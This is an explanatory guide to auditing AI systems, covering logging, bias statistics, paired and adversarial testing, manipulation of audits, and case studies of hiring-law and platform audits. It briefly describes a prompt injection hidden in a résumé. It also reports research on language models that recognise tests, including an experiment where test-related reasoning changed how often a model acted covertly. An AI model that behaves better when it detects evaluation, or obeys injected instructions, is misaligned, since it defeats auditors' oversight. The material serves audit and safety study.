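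The supermarket could throw away the old timestamp and get a new one for the forged chain, but the new one would carry a later date. The auditor should therefore expect a timestamp for every day, ideally with copies kept by a third party. Someone who edits an entry before that day's timestamp can still escape notice, so high-risk uses call for shorter intervals. These methods also don't prevent false entries, because they preserve whatever was written.

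### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems, though its rules are much less detailed than the design by Ojewale and colleagues. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. For most systems, the article does not list what an entry must contain, and it does not mention approvals or protection against tampering.

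The EU AI Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These systems must at least log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which inputs led to a match, and who verified the result. An auditor can use these logs to investigate false matches but not missed ones, because the system need not keep the faces it failed to match, and keeping them would mean storing pictures of everybody who walked past.

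For other systems, appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests how to apply the article. It recommends logging individual outputs to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, and keeping records of training runs and dataset versions to trace the cause. This is sensible, but it is the institute's interpretation, and a provider could argue for logging less.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise (*Article 19*, online copy by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. Article 26(6) also requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control.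 If the ranking program runs on the supermarket's computers, the software company may have no logs to keep, so the contract between the two should settle who stores which logs.

In its July 2026 amendments, the European Union postponed the high-risk rules, including these three articles, whose wording did not change. The new date for hiring software is December 2027.

Six months gives a rejected applicant little time to complain. The woman rejected on 14 May could complain in September, while the entry still existed. If she first heard about the program at Christmas, the supermarket might already have deleted it. The technical file must be kept for ten years, so the description of the program can remain long after the evidence of how it treated her is gone. A regulator could argue that an "appropriate" period for hiring should cover at least the time applicants have to bring a claim. For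 the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to keep data it needs to assess compliance, but this doesn't help if the company has already deleted the entries.

### The technical standard

Two drafts are meant to fill in the detail. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, covers logging for AI systems in general. In the 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a log entry can include a time, a source, an event-type code, the data itself and the event's severity. The draft groups the reasons for making an entry into ordinary operation, automatic monitoring and human oversight.

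The draft lets providers choose which events to log according to risk, but they must explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. They must also document how accurate their timestamps are and what happens when the log runs out of memory. An auditor who finds a gap can then check whether the provider planned it. The draft also calls for each organisation to identify what protection its logs need against tampering.

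The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one and connects it to the AI Act. Once it is final and officially recognised, providers that follow it will be presumed to meet the Act's logging requirements. The May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on retention, log protection, privacy and biometric systems, and is marked on its cover as not yet a European Standard. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that by June the international text had reached its final draft and the European one was out for comment. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the project page of the German standards body DIN, also lists the final draft of the international text. Providers designing systems for December 2027 can use the drafts as a guide, but following them does not yet give any legal presumption.

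### Keeping evidence without hoarding personal data

An auditor wants a log to be complete and permanent, but European data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than necessary. A full log of the ranking program would hold the work histories of thousands of people who never got a job at the supermarket, and a thief or a curious employee could misuse it. A log of overrides also reveals how each manager works. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit trails should not become an excuse for surveillance of workers or users.

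The most obvious remedy is redaction, where the logging software leaves out names and addresses, which the auditor rarely needs. But redaction can also remove evidence. If the supermarket deletes every sign of an applicant's sex, nobody can calculate whether women had a fair chance. It could keep weekly totals for men and women instead, which would be enough to compare interview rates but not to investigate an individual complaint. The July amendments let deployers as well as providers process especially sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

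Redaction also conflicts with the hash chain, since removing a name from an old entry changes its fingerprint just as a forgery would. Keeping personal data out of the chain from the start avoids this. The sample entry records only the application's fingerprint and location, not its contents, and the application is kept in a separate store. When the retention period ends, the supermarket deletes the application and the chain stays intact. Before then, the auditor can open the application and use the fingerprint to check that it is the one the program received. Afterwards, the auditor can still confirm that a decision took place and see the score, but cannot check what the program read.

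A fingerprint is not anonymous if the original data is easy to guess. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer can calculate all their fingerprints almost instantly and look for a match. The software should therefore mix a long random number into the data before calculating the fingerprint, store that number with the application and delete the two together.

The company can restrict access to the logs it keeps. Ojewale and colleagues suggest putting short summaries in the main log and full details in a second log with tighter access. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the draft international standard lets outsiders see logs only if they have permission and can guarantee to store the logs securely and delete them when no longer needed. These conditions are reasonable, but a company could use them to turn away an auditor it dislikes, so an audit contract should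 settle access to the logs before anyone has a reason to refuse it.

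## Testing the system's behaviour

Logs cover only the inputs that a system has already received. An auditor has to run tests to find out how the system would treat other inputs, or whether the system itself causes a difference in outcomes between groups.

### Comparing groups

The simplest test is to compare results across groups. Suppose the applicant-ranking program agrees with experienced recruiters on 91% of 4,000 past applications. It could agree on 92% of the 3,800 applicants under 55 but only 70% of the 200 older ones. The older group is too small to affect the overall figure much, and also too small to measure precisely. With 200 people, the 95% confidence interval for the 70% runs from about 63% to 76%. With 20, it would run from about 48% to 85%. An auditor who wants to check a narrower group, such as older women in one region, has to collect extra applications from them or report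 that there are too few to draw a conclusion.

Agreement rates also don't show whether the errors help or hurt a group, but the "equal opportunity difference" does. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) defines it as the gap between two groups' true positive rates, which here are the shares of suitable applicants whom the program selects. If it selects 420 of 500 suitable women and 450 of 500 suitable men, the difference is 84% minus 90%, or -6 percentage points. New York City's bias audits of hiring tools use selection rates, which auditors can calculate without knowing how suitable the rejected applicants were.

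### How sample size and criterion change the verdict

Suppose the program selects 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.73. That is below the American four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but chance could have moved the ratio in either direction if these 700 people are a sample of all the applicants the program will rank. A standard formula gives an approximate 95% interval:

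interval = R × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a − 1/m + 1/b − 1/n))

R is the ratio, *a* is the number of men selected out of *m*, and *b* is the number of women selected out of *n*. The square root is 0.133, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.26. Since exp(−0.26) is about 0.77 and exp(0.26) is about 1.30, the interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.95. The underlying ratio could therefore be well below or well above 0.8.

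With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the ratio is still 0.73 but the interval narrows to about 0.68 to 0.80. Its upper end is 0.796 before rounding, just below the threshold. Whether the program passes depends on the criterion as well as the sample size:

| Criterion for passing | 700 applicants | 7,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The observed ratio is at least 0.8 | Fail | Fail |
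| The interval does not lie wholly below 0.8 | Pass | Fail |
| The interval lies wholly above 0.8 | Fail | Fail |
| The interval includes 1, which means equal rates | Fail | Fail |

Under the second criterion, the auditor has to prove that the program is unfair, so a company benefits from having few applicants or handing over little data. Under the third, the company has to prove that its program is fair, which can be too strict for small samples. If the program had selected 30% of both the 400 men and the 300 women, the lower end of the interval would still be 0.796, and the program would fail.

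An audit that only compares the observed ratio with 0.8 will fail some fair programs and pass some unfair ones. A program that gives everyone a 30% chance would fail about 27% of the time with 40 men and 30 women, and about 3% of the time with 400 and 300. With the larger groups, a program with a true ratio of 0.75 would pass about 31% of the time. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* likewise concludes that the rule misses many cases of real discrimination and often condemns fair procedures.

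In very large samples, by contrast, even a small difference can be statistically significant. If the program selected 30% of 40,000 men and 29% of 30,000 women, the difference would be significant, although the ratio would be 0.97. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) uses the ratio instead of a significance test for this reason. An auditor should report the ratio and its interval, so that readers can see how large the difference is and how precisely the auditor measured it.

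### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, as published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), allows exceptions in both directions. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can count as evidence of discrimination if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When an employer has too few applicants, agencies may look at a longer period or at similar employers. They may also hold missing records against an employer that has unusually few members of a group on its staff, which gives employers a reason to keep the records an audit needs.

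Failing the rule does not settle a lawsuit either, as the title of *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) suggests. In American law, a practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but harms one group more than another. A worker must show that a particular practice causes this disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, and the worker can reply that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that causes less harm.

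In June 2026, the US Justice Department declared the guidelines containing the rule unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, which pushes employers to make decisions based on race. The commission rescinded the guidelines on 8 December, according to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). The law on disparate impact remains in force, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) had noted in July. According to the National Law Review, the commission said that rescinding its interpretation would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. An auditor can still use 0.8 as a threshold, but should now explain why instead of presenting it as the commission's standard.

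At the same meeting, the commission stopped requiring companies with at least 100 workers to report the race and sex of their staff every year. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, said the reports encourage people to assume that any disparity results from discrimination, and push companies towards illegal quotas. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, replied that losing the data will make discrimination "harder to prove", and cited a waste company whose reports showed only one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years. Both could be right, since a staffing disparity can be a useful reason to start an audit even though it is poor proof of discrimination.

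### Changing one detail at a time

Selection rates can reveal a gap but not its cause. For instance, women might have had less experience in the jobs that the program scores highly. To test whether the program responds to an applicant's sex, the auditor can send it pairs of applications that differ only in one detail, such as the first name. Social scientists call this a correspondence audit. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces the method to field experiments such as one published in 2004, in which employers called back more applicants with distinctively white-sounding names than applicants with the same résumés but distinctively Black-sounding names.

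Suppose the auditor sends 500 pairs and the program treats both applications alike in 470 of them. It selects only the man in 21 of the other pairs and only the woman in nine. If the program favoured neither sex, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The auditor therefore has some evidence that the name matters, even though the selection rates differ by only 2.4 percentage points. Comparing 500 unrelated men with 500 unrelated women would probably not reveal such a small effect, because differences in their experience would obscure it.

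A language model may give different answers to the same application, so some of the 30 disagreements could be random. Random variation should favour men and women about equally often, so the auditor looks at the 21-to-nine split rather than the total. Sending some applications twice, unchanged, would show how much the program's answers vary on their own.

A program can pass this test and still select far fewer women. If it ignores names but lowers scores for gaps in employment, both applications in each pair get the same score because they have the same gaps. Women in the real applicant pool may have more gaps, and comparing selection rates would show the effect. Selection rates are therefore better for detecting unequal results, although a paired test is better for detecting unequal treatment of otherwise identical people.

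Paired tests of language models have produced conflicting results. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) lists some studies that found models favouring women and minorities, others that found penalties against minorities, and one in which the direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models. The studies used different models, names and measures, so comparing them cannot show which of these differences caused the disagreement. The paper therefore reports tests on hiring, lending and medical triage profiles in which only the names were changed.

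*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises a study in which none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Asking a model to rank applications instead of rating them affected the results about as much as the names did. The paper also describes a study of 14.8 million prompts, in which different ways of signalling the same group changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. A paired test with first names measures the effect of those names in that format, so an auditor who wants to draw conclusions about sex or race should use several signals and present applications in the same way as the employer does.

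### Changed inputs and deliberate attacks

A robustness test changes an input in ways that should not affect the answer. For the ranking program, the auditor could add spelling mistakes, reorder the sections of a résumé or convert it to another file format, and count how often the decision changes. If converting the files changes 80 of 1,000 decisions, some applicants' results depend on the file format they used. The criterion should set a limit for such changes, such as 1%. The auditor can also try inputs that differ from the training data, such as applications from a region where the supermarket has just opened. Good results apply only to the kinds of change that the auditor tried.

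In adversarial testing, also called red-teaming, testers search for inputs that make the system fail and use each result to improve the next attempt. For example, a tester might hide an instruction in a résumé telling a language model to give the applicant the highest score. If no attempt succeeds, the auditor should report how skilled the testers were, how long they worked and whether they could inspect the model's internals, because the result depends heavily on all three.

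The success rate of such attacks doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use, because testers deliberately choose unusual inputs. A low failure rate in ordinary use is also poor evidence of security. If one input in a million defeats a filter, ordinary users may never find it, but an attacker who does can use it every time.

### What a clean result proves about rare failures

Suppose an auditor gives a company's email agent 300 tasks and it never discloses private information. This does not prove that the agent never will, but it does limit how often it is likely to. If the chance of a failure on each task is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)^300. The auditor finds the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

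(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a system has no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a run of 300 trials without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time. For any large sample with no failures, the limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

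A limit of 1% may not be low enough. An agent that sends 100,000 emails a month could disclose private information in 1,000 of them without exceeding that limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about ten times as many trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that every trial provides new information. If the auditor ran 30 different tasks ten times each, and the agent nearly always behaves the same way on a given task, the 300 trials provide little more information than 30 would, and the upper limit is close to 10%. Dependence also matters in large studies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles, four from each of 6,006 job postings. An unusual posting could affect all four of its pairs, so treating the pairs as independent could overstate the precision of the result. The same problem arises when researchers use agents' records to estimate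 how often agents misbehave.

Running many tests makes chance findings likely. If an auditor runs 20 independent checks on groups that the program treats fairly, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for discrimination by AI agents, found one ratio below 0.8 among 34 ratios of selection rates. That ratio was 0.774, from a model that selected 50% of applications with names suggesting white men and 64.6% of those with names suggesting Black women. The result was probably not a chance finding, because it was also among four that remained significant in a separate test corrected for multiple comparisons. But it came from only 24 invented profiles and, according to the paper, can't show how a system in real use treats people.

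An auditor who runs several tests can divide the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. The same correction applies when the tests find no failures. If the auditor tests for 20 kinds of failure with 300 trials each and finds none, the auditor can be 95% confident that all 20 failure rates are below about 2%. For one kind of failure tested alone, the limit would be about 1%.

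Selective reporting is harder to correct because the auditor may not know about it. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the company runs ten such tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will have no failures, and the company could show the auditor only that one. The auditor should therefore ask for the records of every test, including those the company abandoned.

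The limit can be misleading if the sample is unrepresentative. Suppose all 300 tasks were in English, but 5% of the agent's real work is in other languages. The test provides no direct evidence about that 5%, and if the agent failed on all of it, the overall failure rate could be about 6%. Adding more English tasks would not help. Intervals for ratios can also mislead when most cases contain no error and a few contain large ones. *Sample Design for Audit Populations* (2018) advises auditors to simulate a range of error rates beforehand to check that their sample is large enough.

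### How an auditee can pass without complying

A company that knows the test in advance can improve its result without improving the system in general. It might adjust the ranking program until men and women get equal scores on the auditor's 500 pairs, while the bias remains in other applications. This can also happen by accident if the test questions end up in the training data. The auditor can reduce the problem by writing new questions for each audit and keeping them secret until the test begins.

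Keeping an audit's questions secret beforehand does not help if the company can recognise them when they arrive. It can then answer them with a different system, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests, or change a few answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public ad library. Reuters reported that Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam ads, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators saw fewer scams, but Meta had avoided the cost of systematically checking its advertisers.

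A company may need very few false answers to hide a gap between groups. Godinot and colleagues prove that the number needed is at least the part of the gap to be hidden multiplied by the size of the smaller group. With 200 people in each group, hiding one percentage point takes two false answers out of 400. In the earlier example of 400 men and 300 women, falsely reporting six more women as selected would raise the ratio from 0.73 to exactly 0.80.

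An auditor can look for false answers by including some questions whose true answers are already known, for example because an ordinary customer has asked them. If the company falsifies *m* of *n* answers and the auditor has *k* known answers, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*

where *q* is the chance that the company can't tell a known question from the others. Even if it never can, 20 known answers would give the auditor only about a 16% chance of detecting six false answers among 700. The auditor would need about 350 known answers for a 95% chance, which is half the audit.

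### Audits that resist manipulation

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real questions in a longer list. For example, the company might have to give answers for 7,000 applications and commit to them. The auditor then reads 700 of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching items from a database without revealing which ones. About a tenth of any false answers would fall among the 700, so the company would need about 60 to expect the effect that six had before, and more to be confident of passing. Godinot and colleagues prove that their method substantially increases the number of false answers needed to hide unfairness, which makes detection more likely.

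The proof is useful in practice only if a regulator can make the company take part and the auditor gets some answers from the system that customers use. Without those answers, the company could respond to the whole list using a fairer model that it never sells. The method protects the measurement from tampering, but it can't show whether the criterion or the list of applications was a good choice.

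In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Godinot et al., 2025), the auditor works out in advance which sets of answers an honest system could plausibly give and treats any other set as suspicious. This works only if the company does not know exactly what the auditor expects. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, and one version can certify fairness on the data the system receives in use. These proofs usually require more computing and more cooperation from the company. Secure hardware can confirm which program ran, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

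None of these methods removes the need for later audits. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) proves that a company's room to manipulate its system after an audit depends mainly on how many cases the auditor did not examine. It also identifies a trade-off between choosing cases that block later manipulation and choosing cases that give an accurate estimate of fairness. In the paper's experiments, the changes after an audit were much smaller than the worst case allowed by the proof. The results apply to a single audit of a fixed system, and the paper suggests studying whether repeated audits and monitoring during use would reduce manipulation.

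### Models that recognise tests

Even if the developer is honest, a language model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness". If the model behaves better as a result, the auditor will underestimate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment on six models. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a prompt came from a test or from ordinary use. At the most informative layer of every model, the probe scored above 0.7, which means that it would order a random test prompt and a random ordinary prompt correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' internal activity therefore differs between the two kinds of prompt, but this does not by itself show that a model uses the difference, and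 the probe might partly be detecting a difference in writing style.

Models that mention being tested often behave more safely, but that correlation alone would not prove that awareness is the cause. Experiments that change a model's reasoning provide stronger evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one in which researchers inserted or removed reasoning about being tested, which changed how often the model acted covertly.

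An auditor can't rely on a model to mention that it has noticed a test. The paper reports the UK AI Security Institute's results for two of Anthropic's earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When the institute asked the models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. However, Opus 4.5 mentioned a test unprompted in 11.0% of interactions, while Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. An auditor who only searched the models' reasoning for such remarks would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 was worse at recognising tests.

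More realistic tests should be harder for a model to recognise, but a capable model may find clues that the auditor missed. The auditor can also compare the model's behaviour in tests with logs of its ordinary use. If it leaks private information in 0.1% of test tasks and 2% of similar real ones, the test result is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use, whether because the model recognised the test or because the test tasks were easier. The comparison works only if the logs are complete and somebody can identify the leaks in them.

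## Reaching a verdict and following it up

After reading the documents, checking the logs and running the tests, an auditor has to turn the results into an opinion. Suppose the supermarket's rules require a manager to review every application that the ranking program rejects. The auditor finds that the program rejected 4,000 applications this year and that nobody reviewed 12 of them. The supermarket broke its rule but followed it in 99.7% of cases, and the auditor has to decide how to report this.

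### Materiality and assurance

A deviation is material if it is large or serious enough to affect the verdict. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors of the largest online platforms to define a materiality threshold, as a number or in words, before they start testing, and to consider whether small deviations add up to a material one. With a threshold of 1%, the 12 missing reviews would be too few to be material by number alone, but they could still be material because of whom they affected, for instance if all 12 applicants had mentioned a disability.

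Auditors also state how confident they are. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts, distinguishes two levels. Reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence, and the auditor can state directly that, for example, "the supermarket complied with its review rule". Limited assurance takes less work, often mainly interviews and a look at summary figures, and the auditor states only that nothing came to light to suggest the supermarket broke the rule.

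The weaker of the two statements can be true simply because the auditor checked too few rejections. If nobody had reviewed 40 of the 4,000 rejections, exactly the 1% threshold, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one of the 40, while one who checked 300 would have about a 96% chance.

The word "assurance" has other uses, as in the AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers. The UK's data protection regulator grades organisations from "high" to "very limited" assurance based on how well they comply.

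Financial auditors give an unqualified opinion if they find no material problem, a qualified one if a material problem is confined to part of the accounts, and an adverse one if it affects the accounts as a whole. If they cannot get enough evidence, they issue a disclaimer of opinion. The European Union's platform audits use the verdicts "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative".

An auditor should decline to give a verdict if missing evidence could change it and there is no other way to get that evidence. If the supermarket has lost its review records for June, the auditor can still judge the other months. The European Commission requires auditors who cannot reach a conclusion to explain why, and readers need that explanation to know whether the audited organization lost records by accident or refused to hand them over. If the criterion required the supermarket to keep the records,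 the auditor should report their absence as a breach.

### One finding in full

An opinion rests on individual findings. This one concerns the manager who raised the program's cut-off without authority, with some invented details.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Only the hiring director may change the cut-off (supermarket hiring policy). |
| Condition | A regional manager raised it from 60 to 70 on 12 May, and it was still 70 on 20 September. |
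| Evidence | Log entries for 10 March and 12 May, which match an outside timestamp from 14 May; an interview with the hiring director, who had not approved the change |
| Consequence | The program rejected 140 applicants who scored from 60 to 69 and would have passed under the approved cut-off. |
| Corrective action | The hiring director restores the cut-off of 60, restricts access to the setting and has a recruiter reconsider the 140 applications. |
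| Deadline | 27 September for the setting, 31 October for the applications |

Because the finding states the condition and the consequence separately, the supermarket can dispute the number of applicants without reopening the question of who changed the setting. The October deadline matters because the supermarket deletes applications after six months and will delete the first of the 140 in mid-November. The auditor should not close the finding based only on a letter promising that the work is done. The follow-up should include trying to change the cut-off from a regional manager's account and reading a sample of the new decisions.

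### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses a covered tool must have it independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race, or how often it scores them above the median.

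Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men complies with it by publishing that ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) observes that the rules also leave much to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

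For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents in autumn 2023. The students searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets these conditions, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up email said that the law did not apply to them. An outsider cannot tell an employer with no tool covered by the law from one that is hiding a bad audit, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

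Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Some employers may have withheld worse results, since several auditors in a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit can be rational, because a bad ratio could help someone who sues the employer, while the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day.

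In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of them. The difference between this figure and nine in 386 is smaller than it looks, because each audit can contain many ratios.

Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, they found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure was 28% if the unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. Some audits did not use real applicants at all, and in at least one the auditor generated the scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the tool treats people.

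The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants rarely know enough to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June of that year. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department responsible had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, which misdirected 75% of them. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

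According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut has since passed a law based partly on New York's, but it requires employers to give notice of hiring tools rather than audit them. Courts there may still consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases.

### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's platform audits end in a formal verdict, unlike New York's. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reaches a conclusion on each legal obligation and recommends improvements, with a timeframe for each. The platform then publishes a report on what it will do in response, and can refuse a recommendation if it explains why.

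In the first round, in 2024, 18 of 19 platforms received a negative opinion. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, count 19 negative opinions in the second round, plus one "positive with comments" for Snapchat and one fully positive opinion for Stripchat, a pornographic site. These results sound worse than they are, because failing a single obligation makes the whole opinion negative. The conclusions on individual obligations were mostly favourable:

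| Conclusion | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Gjorgjiev and colleagues see a measurable improvement in compliance. They work for KPMG, which audits platforms under the Act. The figures can also be read another way. Each column adds up to 100%, so the shares seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Withholding a conclusion that would have been negative would therefore make the results look better.

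Auditors issued disclaimers, which withhold a conclusion, on some of the most important obligations, including the duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to assess and reduce risks to society. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes guidance from an industry group that includes KPMG, Deloitte and EY, the firms that carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The guidance advises auditors, in many cases, not to judge an obligation that the Commission is already investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen. This is a poor reason to decline, since an auditor can judge the available evidence and state its limits. An independent opinion is also especially useful when a regulator already suspects a breach.

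X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, did not follow the guidance and reached negative conclusions on parts of X's risk management. For example, X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but did not produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's investigation among other reasons. An auditee that chooses its own auditor can replace a critical one, as X did for the second round when it hired BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation.

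The criteria are also weak. Auditors base them on benchmarks that the platforms supply, and in the first round they mostly checked procedures. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment but, according to Albert, did not suggest that any particular feature should have had one before launch.

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules, and fines under the Act have since reached €870 million (Scott, 2026, *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise*). The Commission bases fines on its own findings, so the total does not show that the audits led to enforcement. On 4 December 2026, the Commission asked the public for evidence on how well the Act has worked.

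The audits will soon cover a chatbot, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under the audit rules, its first audit period begins four months after the designation, and the auditor has a year from then to finish the report.

### What companies changed after *Gender Shades*

A much earlier audit had no legal force, but the companies it named changed their products within months. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classified people in photographs as male or female. They tested the programs on 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. Each program made the most errors on darker-skinned women.

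Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the original audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

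The three named companies all released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The high error rates at Amazon and Kairos suggest that the improvement was not industry-wide and that being named mattered. The comparison cannot prove this, because nobody had previously tested those two companies' programs on the same photographs. The named companies also knew which kind of test they had failed and could have concentrated on passing it. A lower error rate also does not settle whether anyone should use such a program.

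### Audit-washing

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for weak audits that give a company credibility it has not earned. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares the practice to greenwashing and warns that a bad audit can excuse the harm it should have reduced. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to American regulators. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, but courts ruled against Google several times during the same period in cases suggesting that it had broken wiretapping law.

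Vendors can also overstate the results of hiring audits. Gerchick and colleagues quote one that said its Local Law 144 audit ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

A critical report can also fail to bring about change. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and two years later the auditors' final report harshly criticized its handling of hate speech and election misinformation. Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all, and it was not obliged to adopt any.

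### What separates audits that led to change

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. Only some of the audits led to consequences for the companies or agencies they examined. Academic papers tended to measure a problem without demanding a particular remedy. Journalists' audits had the greatest impact, and one helped end the use of a liver-transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients.

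The effective audits generally named a specific system and its owner, stated what should change, and reached people who could apply pressure, such as judges, regulators or the press. In Idaho, for example, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained a court order that stopped an algorithm from cutting benefits for people with developmental disabilities. By contrast, the hiring-software company HireVue set the scope of an audit it had commissioned, and critics found the result too general to support any specific demand. HireVue did not announce that it would stop analysing candidates' faces until a campaign group had complained to a federal regulator.

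Local Law 144 does badly by these standards. Its audits identify a tool but don't require any change to it, and they are intended for job seekers, who can do little in response except apply elsewhere.

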